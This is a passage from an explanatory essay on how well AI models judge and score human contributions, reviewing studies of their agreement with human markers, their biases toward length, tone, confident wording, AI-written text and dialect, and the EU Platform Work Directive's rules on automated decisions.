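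GitHub records which pull requests a project's maintainers accept, but these decisions are an imperfect benchmark for AI models because they depend on more than the work itself. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's earlier dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. If a model predicted these decisions perfectly, its scores would partly reflect how well contributors knew the maintainers.

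### Student essays

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with those that staff at three British universities had already given to 761 psychology assignments. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which has the same endpoints as alpha and penalises large disagreements most. The best model at each university scored 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 scored highest at Cambridge and lowest at Manchester Metropolitan, so a university that relied on the Cambridge result could have picked the wrong model.

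All three models gave marks closer to the low 60s than staff did. When staff marked two assignments 10 points apart, the models marked them only about 3 points apart. On average, the models marked assignments that staff had placed below 50 nearly 12 points too high, and those with first-class marks about 12 points too low. A platform that paid people by such a score would overpay its weakest contributors and underpay its best.

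Telling the models not to squeeze the marks didn't make any of them more accurate. Averaging the three models' marks didn't solve the problem either, because the models often made the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Manchester had the strongest agreement among the models and the weakest agreement between the models and the staff.

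Human markers are not very consistent either. In earlier studies of comparable marking, correlations between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. GPT-5.4's rank correlation with the staff was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) but below it at Manchester (0.34). Each assignment had only one official mark, so the study can't show whether the Manchester staff were harder to predict because they marked less consistently. Marked examples might also have helped the models, but they were given none. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, also found that agreement depends heavily on context.

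### Conference papers

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three models on 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, a greater honour. All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none rated the talks significantly above the posters. The human reviewers did, giving the talks a median rating of 6.5 out of 10 and the posters 5.3.

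The comparison favours the humans, because their ratings had informed the conference's decisions and each rating was an average over several reviewers, while each model wrote a single review. Even so, the result resembles the narrow spread of the essay marks. Such a model could help decide whether a contribution meets a minimum standard, but would be less useful for deciding which of two good ones deserves more.

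The models were also more likely than human reviewers to flag that a paper hadn't compared its method with existing ones, and less likely to flag the computing power a method needed.

### Answers on Stack Overflow

In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026), online workers with jobs in information technology chose the better of two answers to each of 184 programming questions. Their choice matched the answer the asker had accepted 66 per cent of the time, and a small Llama model's choice 76 per cent of the time.

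But that figure covers only the 104 questions on which the model gave usable output and picked the same answer whatever order the two appeared in. If it had guessed at random on the other 80, it would have matched the workers on about 65 per cent of all 184 questions, no more often than the asker did. The workers may also not be the best benchmark, because they only read the answers, whereas the asker could run the code and see whether it worked. Larger current models would probably do better, but evaluating them would still require deciding whose judgment to treat as correct.

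### Order, length and tone

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed models pairs of answers and changed details that shouldn't affect which answer is better. They counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that would have changed if they had repeated the question unchanged.

The order of two answers now has little effect on a model's verdict. Swapping them changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, but at most 6% for each of five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

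GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five 2026 models penalised it. Some models released in between still favoured longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reported a length preference of +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where zero means no preference, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. A community may want padding penalised (curl asks for short reports), but a contributor with the better answer can still lose by explaining it at too much length.

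Emotional tone and invented citations influenced the newer models' verdicts at least as much as the older models'. This influence is not necessarily all bias, because distrusting an invented citation may be good judgment, and the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight cheaper systems, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation. A typical 2026 language model cost 37 times as much per judgment, so a platform with millions of small contributions to score would have reason to use the cheaper kind. The order of the answers affected all eight systems' judgments. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the typical system's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent. A platform can cancel the effect of order by asking twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averaging the results, but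 this doesn't remove the effect of tone.

### Confident wording

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a model to rewrite each of 504 ICLR papers in a confident and a cautious style, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six AI reviewers then rated both versions. All six gave the confident version the higher rating more often than the cautious one, by a factor of between 1.3 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21 per cent of the papers only in the confident version and 3 per cent only in the cautious one.

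The cautious papers were unusually cautious, with about nine times as many hedging words as the originals. The confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only two of the six reviewers, so excessive hedging seems to lower scores more than extra confidence raises them. Some hedges also carry information. A programmer who writes "this may fix the crash on older phones" has made a smaller claim than one who writes "this fixes the crash". But if both did the same work and only the first admits the uncertainty, a judge that rewards confidence will give the more honest programmer a lower score.

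Corsi and colleagues found that the models tended to give higher marks to essays with more complex sentences, but sentence complexity had no detectable relationship with the staff's marks.

### Text written by AI

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between a product description written by a person and one written by a model. The models chose the model's text 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. But they showed no clear preference for their own writing over another model's. Across products, films and paper abstracts, the estimated preference was about 2 points and could be zero.

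AI models can also favour AI-written text when human judges think the human-written text is better. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written research papers higher scores than human-written ones. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared pairs of papers without knowing who had written them. They chose the human-written paper in 57 per cent of cases and the AI-written one in 33 per cent.

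Even if everyone uses AI, the choice of model can affect scores. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of them score the letters from 1 to 10. Letters from two small models that run on an ordinary laptop scored lowest. The most favoured writer gained 0.45 points on average when the evaluators saw only the letter, but the largest such advantage fell to 0.12 when they also saw the candidate's CV. With the CV included, evaluators favoured their own letters by at most 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no such preference.

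These differences are small, but in the worst pairing of tools about 8% of strong candidates fell behind weaker ones because of the letter alone. The gap was smaller when the judge also saw a CV, which suggests that a platform should show the judge the work itself as well as the contributor's description of it. Pagan and colleagues had no human-written letters to compare, so their results don't show whether the general preference for AI text over human text has shrunk in recent models.

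### Dialect and second languages

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models scored tweets in African American English lower on positive traits, such as calmness, than tweets in Standard American English, and that comparing the two directly made the bias stronger. Rating calmness means judging the writer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to scores for a bug report. But an AI that scores a forum discussion for politeness or helpfulness would be making similar judgments.

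Macharla Vasu and colleagues found much less difference between phrasing typical of native and non-native English writers. Reviewers favoured the native version between 0.9 and 1.3 times as often as the non-native one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Both versions were in grammatical, professional English, so the result is little evidence of how a model would treat a newcomer who makes mistakes.

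GPT-5.5 favoured the native version 6.8 times as often when the researchers told it to put substantial weight on style and presentation. A platform could therefore introduce this bias by asking its AI scorer to reward good presentation.

### When the human raters disagree

Suppose three people rate a contribution 1, 3 and 5 out of 5. The median is 3, so a model that answers 3 matches it, although it agrees with only one of them. If we compare each person with the median of the other two, the people who answered 1 and 5 are each three points off. The model therefore looks better than the average human, even if it gives almost everything a 3.

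He and colleagues found this problem in real ratings. On about half of the commit messages, the volunteers' scores for explaining the reason differed by at least two points. On the most disputed items in another data set, of short descriptions of code, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median rating far better than the human raters agreed with one another. But when the researchers put a human rater in the model's place, that rater had an even bigger lead on items where the other two disagreed. The model's apparent superiority came largely from how the researchers selected the items.

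Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and taking a median is a good way to reduce it. But people can also disagree because they value different things, as neighbours in the village of forty might over the roof repair and the nursing. A model that gives both jobs a middling score may closely match the median neighbour without applying a standard that anyone holds. The Stack Overflow raters' alpha was only 0.30, so high agreement with their majority choice would be weak evidence that a model had found the more valuable answer.

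### Work the model never sees

These tests all gave the model the text to judge, but a platform's records may not contain the work at all. In the example of the online shop that lost its orders, a model could find the triage in the bug reports, but it could find the mentoring only if somebody had written it down. A more capable model can make better use of the records, but it still can't distinguish an unrecorded conversation from one that never happened.

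Judging each item correctly doesn't make the total fair. Amendola and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between Stack Overflow answers by men and women, whose gender they inferred from usernames. Yet the men averaged 1,529 reputation points and the women 973, mainly because the men were more active, writing 47 per cent more answers on average. If the site added up a perfect judge's scores for each answer, much of that gap would remain, and the scores wouldn't show whether someone wrote fewer answers because they were busy helping people elsewhere.

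### How people respond to AI scores

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made a virtual pickaxe and were then evaluated by a human or an AI manager. The human managers were participants who had done very well in training. Two versions of the AI manager were less likely than the humans to raise a worker's rating, but only one of them significantly reduced workers' sense of fairness. The AI-managed workers' lower pay didn't reduce their motivation.

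That is encouraging for a platform that worries about contributors leaving, but less so for the contributors. At Twin Oaks, unequal credit felt bad to members, which helped end the task weights. If people accept a low score more calmly from a machine, a community may take longer to notice that its scores are wrong. The experiment was also brief, and its participants were strangers making a pickaxe. People who have spent years in a community may care more about their standing.

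Contributors may also change what they write, or try to influence the judge directly, once they learn what scores well. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of the job site Freelancer.com, which found that when AI made good applications easy to write, employers could no longer learn much about applicants from them and hired highly able workers 19 per cent less often.

Appealing to the same model would rarely help. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, the degree class stayed the same for 87 to 99 per cent of them, depending on the model. A different model would often repeat the first one's mistake. A useful appeal therefore probably needs a human reviewer who can look at evidence the model didn't have, and a contributor who knows what to challenge. Kaito's users didn't know what to challenge because they couldn't tell why a post had scored zero.

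### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union has made some of these protections a legal requirement for paid platform work. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, protects people who earn money through apps and websites, such as drivers and couriers. *A window of opportunity at risk* cites the EU's estimate of more than 28 million platform workers.

Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and must have humans oversee those systems. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask the platform to explain or review a decision made or supported by these systems, and it must reply to a review request within two weeks. These rights also cover self-employed workers.

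The Directive also bans platforms from processing certain personal data with these systems, including data about private conversations. A platform couldn't, for example, read its couriers' private messages to find out who had been helping newcomers. The ban protects couriers' privacy but also leaves some useful work unrecorded.

The Directive covers only platforms that organise work in return for payment, so it gives no right to human review to unpaid contributors such as volunteer Wikipedia editors. They would have to rely on the EU's general data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions only when the effects are legal or similarly serious. The Directive also requires that a customer request the service, so it may not cover a forum that pays members in tokens for posts they chose to write.

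Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and some have missed the deadline. In August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027. Germany had published no draft by 28 September, according to Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions. Until a country passes its own law, workers there generally can't enforce the Directive against a private platform.
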